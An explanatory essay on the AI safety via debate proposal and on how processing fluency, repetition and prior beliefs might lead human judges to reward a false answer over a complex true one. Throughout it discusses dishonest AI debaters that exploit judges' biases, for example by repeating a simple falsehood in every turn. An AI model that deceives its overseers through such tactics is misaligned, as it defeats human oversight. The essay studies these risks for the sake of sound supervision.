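# Why easy and intuitive claims seem true, and what this means for human judges of AI debates

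## The question and the basic ideas

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their human overseers. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human judge, who may know little about the subject, picks the winner. The method depends on judges picking the true answer more often than a false one. But psychologists have found that people tend to rate a claim as more likely true when it is easy to process or fits their intuition, and that they often keep a quick answer that a little checking would show to be wrong. A judge with these habits might pick a false answer because it is simpler than the true one.

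### An ice cube with a bubble in it

In 2019 OpenAI researchers tried out debates on physics puzzles. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, gives this puzzle as an example. An ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water. When the cube melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise?

The water level stays the same. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, as University of Illinois Physics Van's *Floating Ice* (2007) explains, and melting does not change the weight of the ice. So 20 grams of ice push aside 20 grams of water, or 20 cubic centimetres, and then melt into the same amount. The bubble makes the cube bigger and lets it float higher, but adds almost no weight. In *icebergs in baths what happens to water level*, a forum user, neorich, objected that the level should drop because the air helps to press the ice down and then escapes. The point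 is fair in principle, but air is roughly 800 times less dense than water, so the air in a bubble of 5 cubic centimetres weighs about as much as 0.006 cubic centimetres of water, and nobody would see the difference.

Now the wrong argument. The air escapes, so the ice sinks lower, so it displaces more water, so the level rises.

This argument fits on one line and each step sounds right, but "the ice" changes meaning halfway through, as Barnes and colleagues point out about their own version. Suppose the 20-gram cube has a bubble of 5 cubic centimetres, all of it below the waterline. Of the 20 cubic centimetres under water, 15 are ice and 5 are air. If the air gets out and water fills the hole, the ice does sink, until 20 cubic centimetres of solid ice are under water. The ice alone now displaces 20 cubic centimetres instead of 15, but the total is still 20. The error is to treat the rise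 from 15 to 20 as a rise in the total. Explaining this takes a paragraph and some arithmetic, all of which a judge would have to follow.

### How a debate runs

In ordinary training, developers have people reward an AI system's good answers, but this works only where people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way around this limit, in which a second AI system helps people tell which answers are good. The simplest version of debate has five steps.

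1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so each debater does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to choose the debater "who said the most useful true thing." During training, the same AI system can play both sides, much as programs learn Go by playing against themselves. After training, a user can skip the debate by stopping after step 2 and taking the answer.

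In the original game the debaters choose their own answers and may even agree. Experimenters usually fix the sides in advance, because they want to know whether the truth wins. The honest debater is then the one with the true answer and the dishonest debater the one with a false answer. (Some researchers also use "debate" for a group of AI models that discuss a question and take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) keeps the two apart, and only the kind with a judge matters here.)

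Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side has nothing more to say that could change the judge's mind. It covers a tiny part of the possible arguments about Alaska and Bali. But if both debaters are strong and each chose its best arguments, the outcome is evidence about all the arguments they did not make, just as one game between two Go masters is evidence about who had the better position.

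### Why the truth might win anyway

A complicated truth may still win a debate, despite the ice cube example, because debate is meant to spare the judge the complexity. Suppose, for example, that the debaters are asked how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the dishonest debater gives a count that is too high. The honest debater asks the opponent for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If these add up to the false total, at least one must be wrong, so the honest debater picks a wrong one and asks for that range to be split again. After about 20 halvings, the two sides disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime, instead of checking all million.

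Irving and colleagues generalise this with a theorem from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources they take to solve. Replace the judge with a fast algorithm H that checks statements. Given a question q and one debater who supplies a piece of evidence x, H can settle questions of the form "is there an x that makes H(q, x) accept?" An opponent who replies with y makes the game stronger:

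∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Here the debater who moves first wins only if there is some x that no possible reply can defeat. Each extra turn adds another "for some" or "for every" to this condition. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate with perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. That class goes far beyond what H could answer alone.

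Under the theorem, one can choose a suitable H for each such problem, and an H chosen this way gets the final step right every time. Human judges can't be chosen to meet that specification, so for people the scheme rests on a further premise, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If it holds, debaters who train long enough should find that honesty works better than lying. Irving and colleagues say explicitly that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical matter. Researchers still test this premise. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, restate it and report that manipulative styles of argument moved human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them.

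The 2018 paper had little evidence of its own. In its one formal experiment, the debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they chose to reveal. Shown six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters picked the pixels and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during the debate. The classifier's mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. The paper notes that this clustering may be an artefact of a rule that debaters could reveal only lit pixels, but it does show an adversary finding a judge's weak points. Because the judge was software, the experiment did not test how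 a person's existing beliefs affect their judgment.

### What depends on the judge

Irving and colleagues anticipated problems with human judges. If Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind, because a debate follows a single line of argument and Bob's may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. In the ice cube case, the rule that a floating object displaces its own weight would be such a premise for a judge who had never learned it. Psychologists use the term belief bias for the tendency to assess an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion rather than by whether the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues also worry that a judge who sees one of two points refuted may still believe the more moving one, although under the rules a single exposed flaw should be enough to decide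 the debate. OpenAI conceded in its public announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), that people might be poor judges, either because they lack the ability or because they will believe what they want to.

A year later, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) made this its main subject. Irving and Askell argue that debate amplifies a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust can reach better answers than they could alone, because the honest debater shows them where to look. A judge who welcomes misleading evidence and resists corrections rewards debaters for supplying more of it. Irving and Askell therefore suspect that debate works only above some threshold of judging ability. They call this an intuition, allow that the threshold may vary widely between questions, and say nobody knows whether people are above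 it. Machine learning research cannot settle that, so they asked for experiments on people, with humans standing in for the AI debaters where necessary.

They had informally tried a few such debates on questions in theoretical computer science. In one, a layperson who was present throughout chose the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. In a later debate on another question, the judge could interrupt with questions, and everyone who judged it identified the honest side. Two debates among colleagues cannot establish much, but the failure is instructive because the honest debater lost over a misunderstanding the judge had before the argument began.

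Irving and Askell also list conditions for a fair test of debate, some of which are useful for weighing any debate experiment. The false answer has to be plausible, or the honest debater wins for uninteresting reasons. The debaters must know more than the judge, and the judge must be able to check at least some facts. The liar must also be skilled. People are often out of practice at defending falsehoods or reluctant to do it, so beating an amateur liar may be weak evidence that an honest debater would beat a trained AI system.

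### Fluency, plausibility and intuition

*Processing fluency* is how easy it feels to read, recall or understand something, and disfluency is the opposite. *Fluency, prediction and motivation*, a paper on aesthetic judgement, separates perceptual fluency (how easily one makes something out) from conceptual fluency (how easily one works out what it means). Repetition, visual clarity and the choice of font are among the many things that can raise fluency, according to *Make It Short and Easy*, a paper on usernames and trust. Fluency is a feeling in the reader, so the same sentence can be fluent for a physicist and hard for other readers.

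People use this feeling as information. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* compares this to leaving an exam that felt easy and concluding that it went well. The inference is right often enough for people to rely on it, but it is sometimes badly wrong.

*Plausibility* here means how well a claim made by someone else fits what a person already believes, before they hear any argument. A closely related idea is the *intuitive answer*, a person's own first response to a question, which comes to mind quickly, without working through the problem. A debate judge may well form an intuitive answer about the melting ice before either debater speaks, and then find the debaters' claims more or less plausible.

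Psychologists often attribute such quick answers to *Type 1 thinking*, which is fast and takes little effort, and contrast it with *Type 2 thinking*, which is slow and deliberate. Theories differ on how the two interact. Irving and Askell expect direct questions to collect mostly Type 1 judgments, and they want a method that draws on both types. Debate could do this if the opponent's objections make the judge stop and work through the problem, but it could also just give the judge better reasons for their first impression.

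### Easy, simple and plausible are different things

Discussions of this subject often conflate three properties of a claim: being easy to read, being simple in structure, and agreeing with what the reader already thinks. The ice cube puzzle shows how they differ. "The level rises" and "the level stays the same" are about equally easy to read, but the case for the false answer is simpler, with fewer steps and no need to distinguish the ice from the ice plus the air. Which answer is more plausible depends on the judge. Someone who half remembers the puzzle from school will expect no change and may need no argument.

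How easy a claim is to read or follow doesn't always match how believable it seems. "Bananas are berries" is short, clear and botanically true, but it strikes most people as wrong. "Paris is the capital of France" is hard to read in pale grey print on a white page, but nobody doubts it. An explanation for a late train that involves a signal fault, a missing driver and a flock of sheep is complicated, but a regular passenger may find it perfectly believable.

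The distinction matters because experimenters vary these properties differently. They change ease of reading by altering the print or repeating the sentence, structure by changing the number of causes or steps in an explanation, and plausibility by choosing claims that people already accept or reject. So a finding that clear print raises belief does not show that people believe short explanations more than long ones, and neither finding would show that a judge keeps a prior opinion despite a good rebuttal.

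The properties overlap in practice. A shorter argument, for example, is usually quicker to read. Agreement may also produce fluency, since people can more easily integrate information that fits their existing beliefs. *Metacognitive effects of attitudinal (in)congruence on social media* proposes this mechanism but notes that few studies have tested it directly and that most of those concern stereotypes. If the mechanism is real, a familiar falsehood has two advantages, because it matches the judge's opinion and feels easier to take in.

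### The prediction

These ideas suggest a testable prediction that, when two debaters are equally skilled, the honest one loses more often if the truth is complex or counterintuitive than if it is simple and expected.

The prediction assumes equally skilled debaters because a stronger debater can win from the wrong side for reasons unrelated to the judge's psychology. AI debate meets this condition fairly naturally when one system argues both sides, though that system might still be better at defending some kinds of answer than others. Complexity and counterintuitiveness need separate tests, since the prediction could hold for one but not the other.

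Honest debaters could win less often on counterintuitive questions, as predicted, and debate could still reward honesty. Suppose the honest debater wins 90% of debates on simple questions and 70% on counterintuitive ones. Debate then rewards honesty on both. If the figures were 60% and 45%, training on the counterintuitive questions would reward lying. According to Barnes and colleagues, the best strategy is honest as long as judges prefer honesty to every dishonest strategy more than half the time. This condition is demanding because an honest debater can have a high average win rate against ordinary opponents and still reliably lose to one particular trick.

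A debate can still help judges when the truth is at a disadvantage. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that human judges went from 41.3% correct before a debate to 57.6% after it. Judges who start out wrong can gain a lot from hearing both sides and still be wrong more often than judges who started out right.

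## Truth ratings for repeated and easy-to-read statements

The simplest evidence that ease affects belief comes from experiments in which people read single statements, without any debate or argument, and rate how true each one seems. Researchers vary something unrelated to a statement's truth, such as whether the reader has seen it before, and check whether the ratings change. Repetition raises ratings most reliably, and psychologists call this increase the *illusory truth effect*.

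### The standard experiment

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino introduced the method in 1977. Their participants rated the validity of a list of statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Some statements were repeated each time and the rest were new. Participants gave repeated statements higher ratings than new ones, whether the statements were true or false. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a paper on whether this effect extends to opinions, gives "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies" as one of the false statements.

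Most later experiments have two phases. In the exposure phase, people read a set of statements, often while doing a task unrelated to truth. In the test phase, they rate the truth of a mixture of old and new statements. The effect is the difference between the average ratings of the old and new statements.

Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, ran an unusually careful version, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before they collected any data. They had 77 people rate 240 trivia statements, then kept the 64 true and 64 false ones that people were least sure about. One true statement was "The area between the eyebrows is called the Glabella", and one false statement was "A galactic year takes 2500 terrestrial years". Participants first sorted 64 of the statements into topics such as sport or geography, which made them read each one but gave them no reason to ask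 whether it was true. Immediately afterwards, they rated 16 of these and 16 new statements on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). They rated a different set of 32 statements after a day, a week and a month. The analysis included 567 people.

| Delay | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference | People showing the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 | 75% |
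| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 | 72% |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 | 71% |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 | 61% |

A single earlier reading raised a statement's truth rating by about two thirds of a scale point at first and by about a seventh of a point after a month. Across all four sessions, 85% of participants rated repeated statements higher on average than new ones. Careless reading doesn't seem to explain the result, because people who sorted the statements more accurately showed the effect at least as strongly.

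Henderson and colleagues had predicted that the effect would change with the delay, but an earlier meta-analysis had found no difference between studies with short and long delays. The studies in the meta-analysis also differed in their statements, tasks and participants. Henderson and colleagues varied the delay for the same people, so their result is the better evidence, at least for plausible trivia.

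### Contrast, rhyme, names and photos

Repetition makes a statement familiar as well as easy to read. To separate the two, other experimenters showed people each statement only once and varied how easy it was to read.

*Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people some statements in black on white and others in faint yellow on white. People called the faint statements true about as often as chance and the clear ones more often than chance, regardless of which were actually true. Unkelbach (2007) replicated the finding, and also reversed it by first training people on examples in which clear print went with false statements.

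Print contrast affects truth ratings less than repetition does, as a reviewer notes in the *Peer Review File* of a recent meta-analysis. Researchers sometimes conclude that ease of seeing matters less than ease of understanding, but the reviewer cautions that nobody has checked whether the two manipulations make reading feel easier by the same amount. Yellow print may make reading only slightly harder, which could explain the weaker effect.

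McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) took little-known rhyming sayings, such as "Woes unite foes", and wrote versions with the same meaning but no rhyme, such as "Woes unite enemies". People judged the rhyming versions to be more accurate descriptions of human behaviour. This finding applies less directly to AI debates than it seems to, because sayings of this kind have no settled truth value that a judge could get right or wrong.

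In *People with Easier to Pronounce Names Promote Truthiness of Claims*, Newman, Sanson and colleagues (2014) told 105 psychology students that some international students had supplied their favourite trivia, and that some of it was wrong. Each student then saw 16 claims, such as "Turtles are deaf", each next to the name of its supposed source. Half the names were easy for these students to pronounce (such as Andrian Babeshko) and half were hard (such as Yevgeny Dherzhinsky). The researchers matched the easy and hard names for region of origin and number of syllables, and rotated them so that every claim appeared equally often with each kind.

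Students called 55% of the claims true when the name was easy and 50% when it was hard, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. Whether a claim was actually true made a larger difference, even though the researchers had picked claims that people find hard. Students accepted 58% of the true claims and 47% of the false ones. Easy names raised acceptance of both true and false claims. Replications of this result are harder to find than replications of the repetition effect, and one experiment with 16 claims and eight pairs of names is weak evidence for a general rule.

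Newman had earlier shown a similar shift with photographs. People were more likely to accept "The liquid metal inside a thermometer is magnesium" when it appeared beside a photo of a thermometer, although the photo didn't show which metal was inside. They were also more likely to accept claims about a celebrity that came with a few words describing the celebrity's looks and profession. Newman and colleagues suspect that photos, unlike names, work by helping people imagine apparent reasons for the claim. If so, ease explains only part of the photo effect. Of these effects, it may also be the closest to what a debater does, since a vivid but irrelevant detail can help a judge picture a false answer.

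Earlier work suggested that concrete wording makes statements seem truer than abstract wording does. In a thesis on such effects, Henderson tried to replicate this in two experiments but found no effect larger than the smallest size Henderson had decided in advance would matter.

### How large the repetition effect is

Psychologists usually express such effects as d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. Hedges' g, used below, is nearly the same but corrects for small samples. In 2010, Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies of repetition. They found d = 0.50 for the usual comparison between repeated and new statements, and d = 0.39 when they compared ratings of the same statement before and after repetition.

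A newer and larger analysis gives a lower figure for the usual comparison. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 366 effects from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The plain average, reported in *Supplementary Information to Systematic review and meta-Analysis*, is g = 0.57. But smaller studies tended to report larger effects, as one would expect if small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. Ye and colleagues therefore estimated how the effects shrink as studies become more precise and extended the trend to a perfectly precise study, which lowered the average to 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

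That number is uncertain. Many of the studies did not report how much ratings varied, so Ye and colleagues filled in 136 missing standard deviations and 282 missing correlations. Depending on the values they assumed, the corrected average ranged from 0.35 to 0.44. They also warn that the correction is less accurate when effects differ a lot between studies, as they do here. By their variance estimates, the effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average.

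Henderson, Westwood and Simons had also planned a meta-analysis for *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (2021). They decided that a valid one wasn't possible because about half the studies gave no usable measure of variation, so they catalogued the literature instead. Of the 129 studies that reported an overall test, 96% reported a positive result. Even if the effect is real, studies of this size should find it less often than that, which suggests that some negative results were never published. Only three of the 93 catalogued papers repeated somebody else's experiment. Still, the preregistered experiment with delays found the effect clearly, so selective publication may have inflated the average effect but can't have created all of it.

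### What half a standard deviation means

A simple model can convert d into a change in the percentage of people who call a statement true. Suppose that readers' impressions of how true a statement is follow a bell curve, and that readers answer "true" whenever their impression passes a fixed point. If people call a new statement true 50% of the time, shifting the curve by d = 0.5 raises that to about 69%, and shifting it by the corrected average of 0.37 raises it to 64%. The 0.37 shift adds fewer percentage points when hardly anyone accepts the statement, raising 5% to about 10%.

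These percentages may be too high. Researchers often calculate d from each participant's average over many statements. Averages vary less than single answers, so a modest change in percentage points can produce a sizable d. In the experiment on names, for example, the effect of about 0.3 would mean a rise of about 11 points under the model, but the students' answers moved by only 5.

The delay experiment allows a fairer conversion because the spread it reports, about 1.4 points, seems to be the spread of the ratings themselves. Using that figure, the effect is d = 0.47 immediately and d = 0.10 after a month. An evenly balanced statement would go from 50% to 68% with the immediate effect and to 54% with the effect after a month.

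*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 303 effects from experiments in which people rated the accuracy of real news and of news that fact-checkers had identified as false. People rated the real news as more accurate by d = 1.12, about three times the average effect of repetition. The materials differ, because trivia experimenters pick statements that people can't tell are true or false, and that choice lets repetition affect ratings as much as it does.

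### Where the effect grows and shrinks

Ye and colleagues compared the averages for different kinds of study. The table gives those that matter most for a judge.

| Kind of study | Average effect (g) | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements, mostly trivia | 0.41 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| People only read or heard the statements at first | 0.47 | 73 |
| People first did a task unrelated to truth | 0.42 | 213 |
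| People judged truth at the first reading | 0.10 | 78 |
| No hint about truth at the first reading | 0.43 | 287 |
| A hint that the statement was true | 0.70 | 33 |
| A hint that the statement was false | −0.18 | 40 |

Repetition has a smaller effect on belief in headlines than in trivia, perhaps because headlines make people more wary, or because researchers who use headlines don't select for statements of uncertain truth. Repetition also did not reliably raise belief in headlines phrased as questions. The effect showed no detectable difference between statements people read and statements they heard, or between online and laboratory studies. Paraphrases raised belief about as much as exact repetitions, though only 16 of the effects involved paraphrase.

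Ye and colleagues found that repetition raised ratings of both true statements (0.46) and false ones (0.33), with no statistically significant difference between the two increases. Repetition therefore does little to help people tell true statements from false ones, and mostly makes them more likely to say "true". *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, a modelling study of response times, also attributes part of the effect to this kind of response bias.

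The averages come from a narrow range of situations. In the systematic map by Henderson and colleagues, 75% of the 181 studies used trivia and 82% repeated the statements word for word. Most tested people in the same session that they first saw the statements, and only 6% of the tests came more than a month later. More than half the studies used students. All the published work came from 12 Western countries, almost half of it from the United States. Ye and colleagues found one later paper from Asia and one from South America, so the evidence is still mostly Western.

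The most serious gap between these studies and a debate may be the number of repetitions. A debater can repeat a claim in every turn, but about 85% of the studies in the map showed each statement once in the exposure phase, and Ye and colleagues left out studies that showed a statement more than once before the rating.

### Does knowing better help?

Repetition can make a statement seem truer even to people who know it is false. Psychologists had long assumed that it affected only people who didn't know the answer. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio, Brashier and colleagues included statements that contradicted what people knew, such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" for people who know the Pacific is larger. They determined what people knew either from general norms or by testing the participants themselves. Repetition raised the truth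 ratings of these statements about as much as those of unfamiliar ones.

They also compared two models of how people arrive at an answer. Let K be the chance that a person retrieves knowledge that settles the matter, F the chance that the ease of a statement leads them to say "true", and G the chance that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. If knowledge comes first, ease matters only when the search for knowledge fails. The chance of accepting a false statement is then

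(1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

If ease comes first, people consult their knowledge only when the statement does not feel easy enough to accept straight away, and the chance is

F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose, for illustration, that people guess "true" half the time (G = 0.5), and that repetition raises F from 0 to 0.2. For a falsehood they know nothing about (K = 0), both models predict a rise from 50% to 60%. For a falsehood they recognise nine times out of ten (K = 0.9), the knowledge-first model predicts a rise from 5% to 6%, and the ease-first model predicts a rise from 5% to 24%. For true statements, both formulas reduce to 1 − (1 − K)(1 − F)(1 − G), so the models make the same predictions. Researchers can therefore distinguish the models only by testing falsehoods that people know to be false.

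The ease-first model fitted the 2015 data better, and for ten years the accepted lesson was the one in the paper's title. In December 2025, *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* challenged that lesson, identifying two problems with the knowledge-first model as Fazio and colleagues had set it up. The technical problem is that F and G appear only in the combination F + (1 − F) × G, which means that many different pairs of values fit the data equally well and nobody can estimate F and G separately.

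The other problem is that the original model used the same K for true and false statements, though it is probably easier to confirm a true statement than to detect a false one. Someone who remembers that many desert animals sleep during the day will immediately match that memory to a statement that they do. A statement that they sleep at night is a poorer cue for the memory, and the reader must also notice the conflict.

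The group corrected the model by allowing K to be lower for falsehoods, then fitted both models to data from six earlier papers. The ease-first model lost most of its advantage. One data set, from a study that included children, still clearly favoured it, another favoured the knowledge-first model, and overall the data favoured neither. The group then ran two experiments with 324 people, focused on false statements so implausible that people firmly know they are false, because the models' predictions differ most for these statements. The results strongly favoured the knowledge-first model.

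The new experiments are the more direct test, and they fit with Ye and colleagues' observation that repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements seem truer. But the result may be stronger evidence against the ease-first model than for its rival. In the bell-curve model above, knowledge and ease both affect a single impression, and neither comes first. That model also predicts only a small rise for statements that almost nobody believes, so a small effect at the bottom of the scale is compatible with repetition affecting everyone.

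Some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as knowing. According to Henderson and colleagues, only 8% of the studies in their map tested whether participants already knew the answers, and in one experiment people could answer 36% of the questions that norms had classed as unknown. Some participants must also have half forgotten facts classed as known. Firm knowledge seems to protect people quite well, and shaky knowledge much less. This protection is of limited use in debate, which is meant for questions on which the judge has no firm knowledge.

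### Accuracy instructions and warnings

The timing of a person's scepticism seems to matter more than the amount. When people judge the truth of each statement as they first read it, repeating it later has almost no effect on how true they rate it. The average effect in the table is 0.10, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found the same in two experiments with claims about products. People who had only read the claims later rated the repeated ones as truer than new ones. People who had judged the truth of each claim as they read it later rated old and new claims as equally true. Labelling most of the claims as advertising rather than as scientific findings made no difference, so a generally untrustworthy setting did not protect people as judging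 each claim did.

An early judgment may protect people from the effect of repetition by prompting them to recall what they know, so that ease matters less afterwards. Or people may remember their first answer and stick to it, which would remove the effect without making them more accurate. Ye and colleagues say that the protection remains after allowing for people's memory of the statements, which counts against a pure memory explanation. They also say the protection fades after about two days.

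General warnings reduce the effect less. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference in its size between studies that told people at the outset that some statements were false (0.34) and studies that did not (0.44). Warnings just before the ratings made no difference either (0.38 with a warning, 0.37 without). These comparisons are between different studies. A reviewer in the *Peer Review File* points to a direct experiment by Jalbert and colleagues (2020), in which a warning before the first reading reduced the effect and a warning before the test did not. Both results fit the idea that the effect depends on the first reading. The effect also persists when people are paid for accurate answers or given time to think at the test.

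Specific information reduces the effect of repetition much more than general suspicion does. In studies that marked particular statements as false at the first reading, people later rated those statements as slightly less true than new ones. Feedback after the whole list had the strongest effect, averaging −0.90. Statements from a source that people knew to be unreliable averaged −0.21. With a plain "false" label, people still rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, with an average effect of 0.27. Each of these averages is based on 5 to 16 effects, so their order could easily change.

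### A judge reading one long debate

People in these experiments rate dozens of unconnected statements at a few seconds each and never hear a reason for or against any of them, whereas debaters give judges reasons. Since people rely on ease most when they have little other information, a good argument should make judges rely on it less.

The judge also knows from the start that one side is wrong and has to find out which. That resembles the condition in which repetition has almost no effect. But people in that condition judged each statement as they read it, while a debate judge may read several pages before reaching a verdict. In the ice cube debate, a judge might focus on whether the water level rises and not examine the supporting claim that the ice sinks, which will be familiar by the third time it appears. Asking judges to mark each claim as true or false when it first appears would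 bring debate closer to the protective condition, but it might also make them less willing to correct early mistakes.

Debaters repeat their claims within minutes, the interval at which Henderson and colleagues measured the largest effect. If both debaters repeat their answers equally often, the gains should roughly cancel, because repetition helps truths and falsehoods by similar amounts. The dishonest debater gains an edge only by repeating more, which is easy with a simple falsehood. Under a word limit, "the air escapes, so the ice sinks" fits into every turn, while the explanation of why total displacement stays the same may fit into only one. None of the experiments tested this.

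The honest debater also has to restate a false claim to refute it. According to Ye and colleagues, current evidence suggests that psychologists overstated the risk of such corrections backfiring by making the falsehood more familiar. But the judge cannot treat a debater's "that is false" the way people in the experiments treated the researchers' feedback, because both debaters say it about each other's claims.

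A rough calculation shows when this edge would matter. Suppose a judge would pick the honest debater 60% of the time, and greater familiarity pushes the verdict towards the false answer. Under the bell-curve model, a push of 0.10, the average for people who judge truth as they read, lowers the figure to 56%. A push of 0.37, the overall average, lowers it to 45%, and training would then reward lying. The 45% figure is probably too pessimistic, for the reasons already given about converting d and about judges who are looking for the truth. Even with a push of 0.37, a judge who starts at 80% would still choose the honest debater 68% of the time.

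## Why ease of processing is taken as a sign of truth

Repetition and clear print make a statement easier to process without affecting whether it is true, yet people treat that ease as evidence of truth. Psychologists have proposed several explanations. People may have learned that easy statements tend to be true. Repetition may build up memories that support a statement. Or ease may feel good, and people may mistake that feeling for a sign of truth. More than one of these explanations could be right, but they lead to different predictions about when a judge would stop trusting an easy claim.

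### A learned cue

If people learn from experience that ease goes with truth, different experience should teach them the opposite. *Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007) tested this with a training phase. Participants saw statements that were plainly true or false, such as "A day has 24 h" and "Aluminum is heavier than gold". For one group, the true statements appeared in legible colours and the false ones in faint colours. For another group, the colours were reversed. Participants then judged obscure claims, such as one about how cactuses reproduce. The first group was more inclined to believe legible claims, as untrained people are, and the second was more inclined to believe faint ones. In a further experiment, people who had learned to distrust legible print also distrusted repeated statements.

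That last result suggests that people notice that a statement is easy to process but not why. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* casts doubt on this. In one experiment, feedback showed students that repeated statements were false and new ones true, but when the feedback stopped, they still leaned towards calling repeated statements true. In the other, students learned to distrust legible print and then judged statements that varied in both legibility and repetition. They treated legible print as a sign of falsehood but still favoured repeated statements. Both experiments were small, with 45 and 53 students. The results still fit the learned-cue account, because a lifetime of experience may link repetition to truth much more firmly than it links legible print to truth.

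Feedback on past debates might therefore teach judges to distrust smooth writing, but a short course may not change how they respond to repetition. Feedback could also make judges too distrustful, so that they hold clear writing against an honest debater. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) compares the trained participants to experienced readers of murder mysteries, who know that the obvious suspect is never guilty. Such readers presumably don't apply this rule elsewhere, and judges might likewise apply what they learn only to debates.

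### Matching memories

Unkelbach and Rom (2017), in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, explain the repetition effect by what people have in memory. The words of a statement call up things the reader already knows about, called references. The more references a statement has, and the more coherently they are linked, the truer it seems. Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025), in *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, give the example of a statement that Manfred von Richthofen, the "Red Baron", was a German fighter pilot in the First World War. A first reading may link separate memories of the Red Baron and the war. On the second reading the links already exist, so the statement is easier to process and more believable.

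On this account, a new statement should also seem truer if it fits the links that earlier statements created. In *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements*, Zhou and Ding (2025) found this effect for statements that people could infer from ones they had read. For example, someone who has read that one river is longer than a second, and that the second is longer than a third, should find it easier to believe that the first is longer than the third. But legible print adds no links between memories, so the referential account can't easily explain why legibility affects belief.

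### A good feeling

The affective account starts from evidence that easy processing is mildly pleasant. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* cites several studies in which easily processed stimuli increased activity in the muscles people use to smile. If people believe repeated statements because the statements feel pleasant, they should also be more likely to believe statements with pleasant content.

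Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) wrote 60 false statements in pleasant and unpleasant versions for *Fluency and positivity as possible causes of the truth effect*. One pleasant version was that over 100 people a year succeed in climbing a certain mountain, and the unpleasant version was that over 100 a year die trying. Readers rated the two kinds about equally true, at 54 and 53 on a scale from 0 to 100. In a second study, repetition raised the share of "true" answers from 41% to 69% for pleasant statements and from 46% to 72% for unpleasant ones. Only 18 people were in that condition, so a modest effect of pleasantness could have gone undetected.

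Stump, Rummel and Voss (2021), in *Is it all about the feeling?*, found signs that feelings contribute to the effect of repetition on judgments of truth. They flashed a happy, sad or neutral face for 17 milliseconds before each judgment. Sad faces reduced the repetition effect when a week had passed since the first reading, but not after ten minutes. In another experiment, they falsely told some participants that hidden images might be affecting their feelings. These participants showed a smaller repetition effect, as one would expect if they attributed a good feeling to the images when it came from repetition.

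*Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* found that repetition can make claims seem more true or more fake, depending on the question people are answering. This is harder to explain with the affective account, because a good feeling should make people less likely to answer "fake". Learning explains more of these results than feeling does, though feeling may still contribute.

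### Easier than what?

How true a statement seems depends more on how easy it feels compared with the statements around it than on how easy it feels by itself. In *Mix me a list*, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2009) tested some participants on a mixture of repeated and new statements and others on only repeated ones. The mixture produced a strong truth effect. With only repeated statements, the effect vanished, although those statements were just as familiar.

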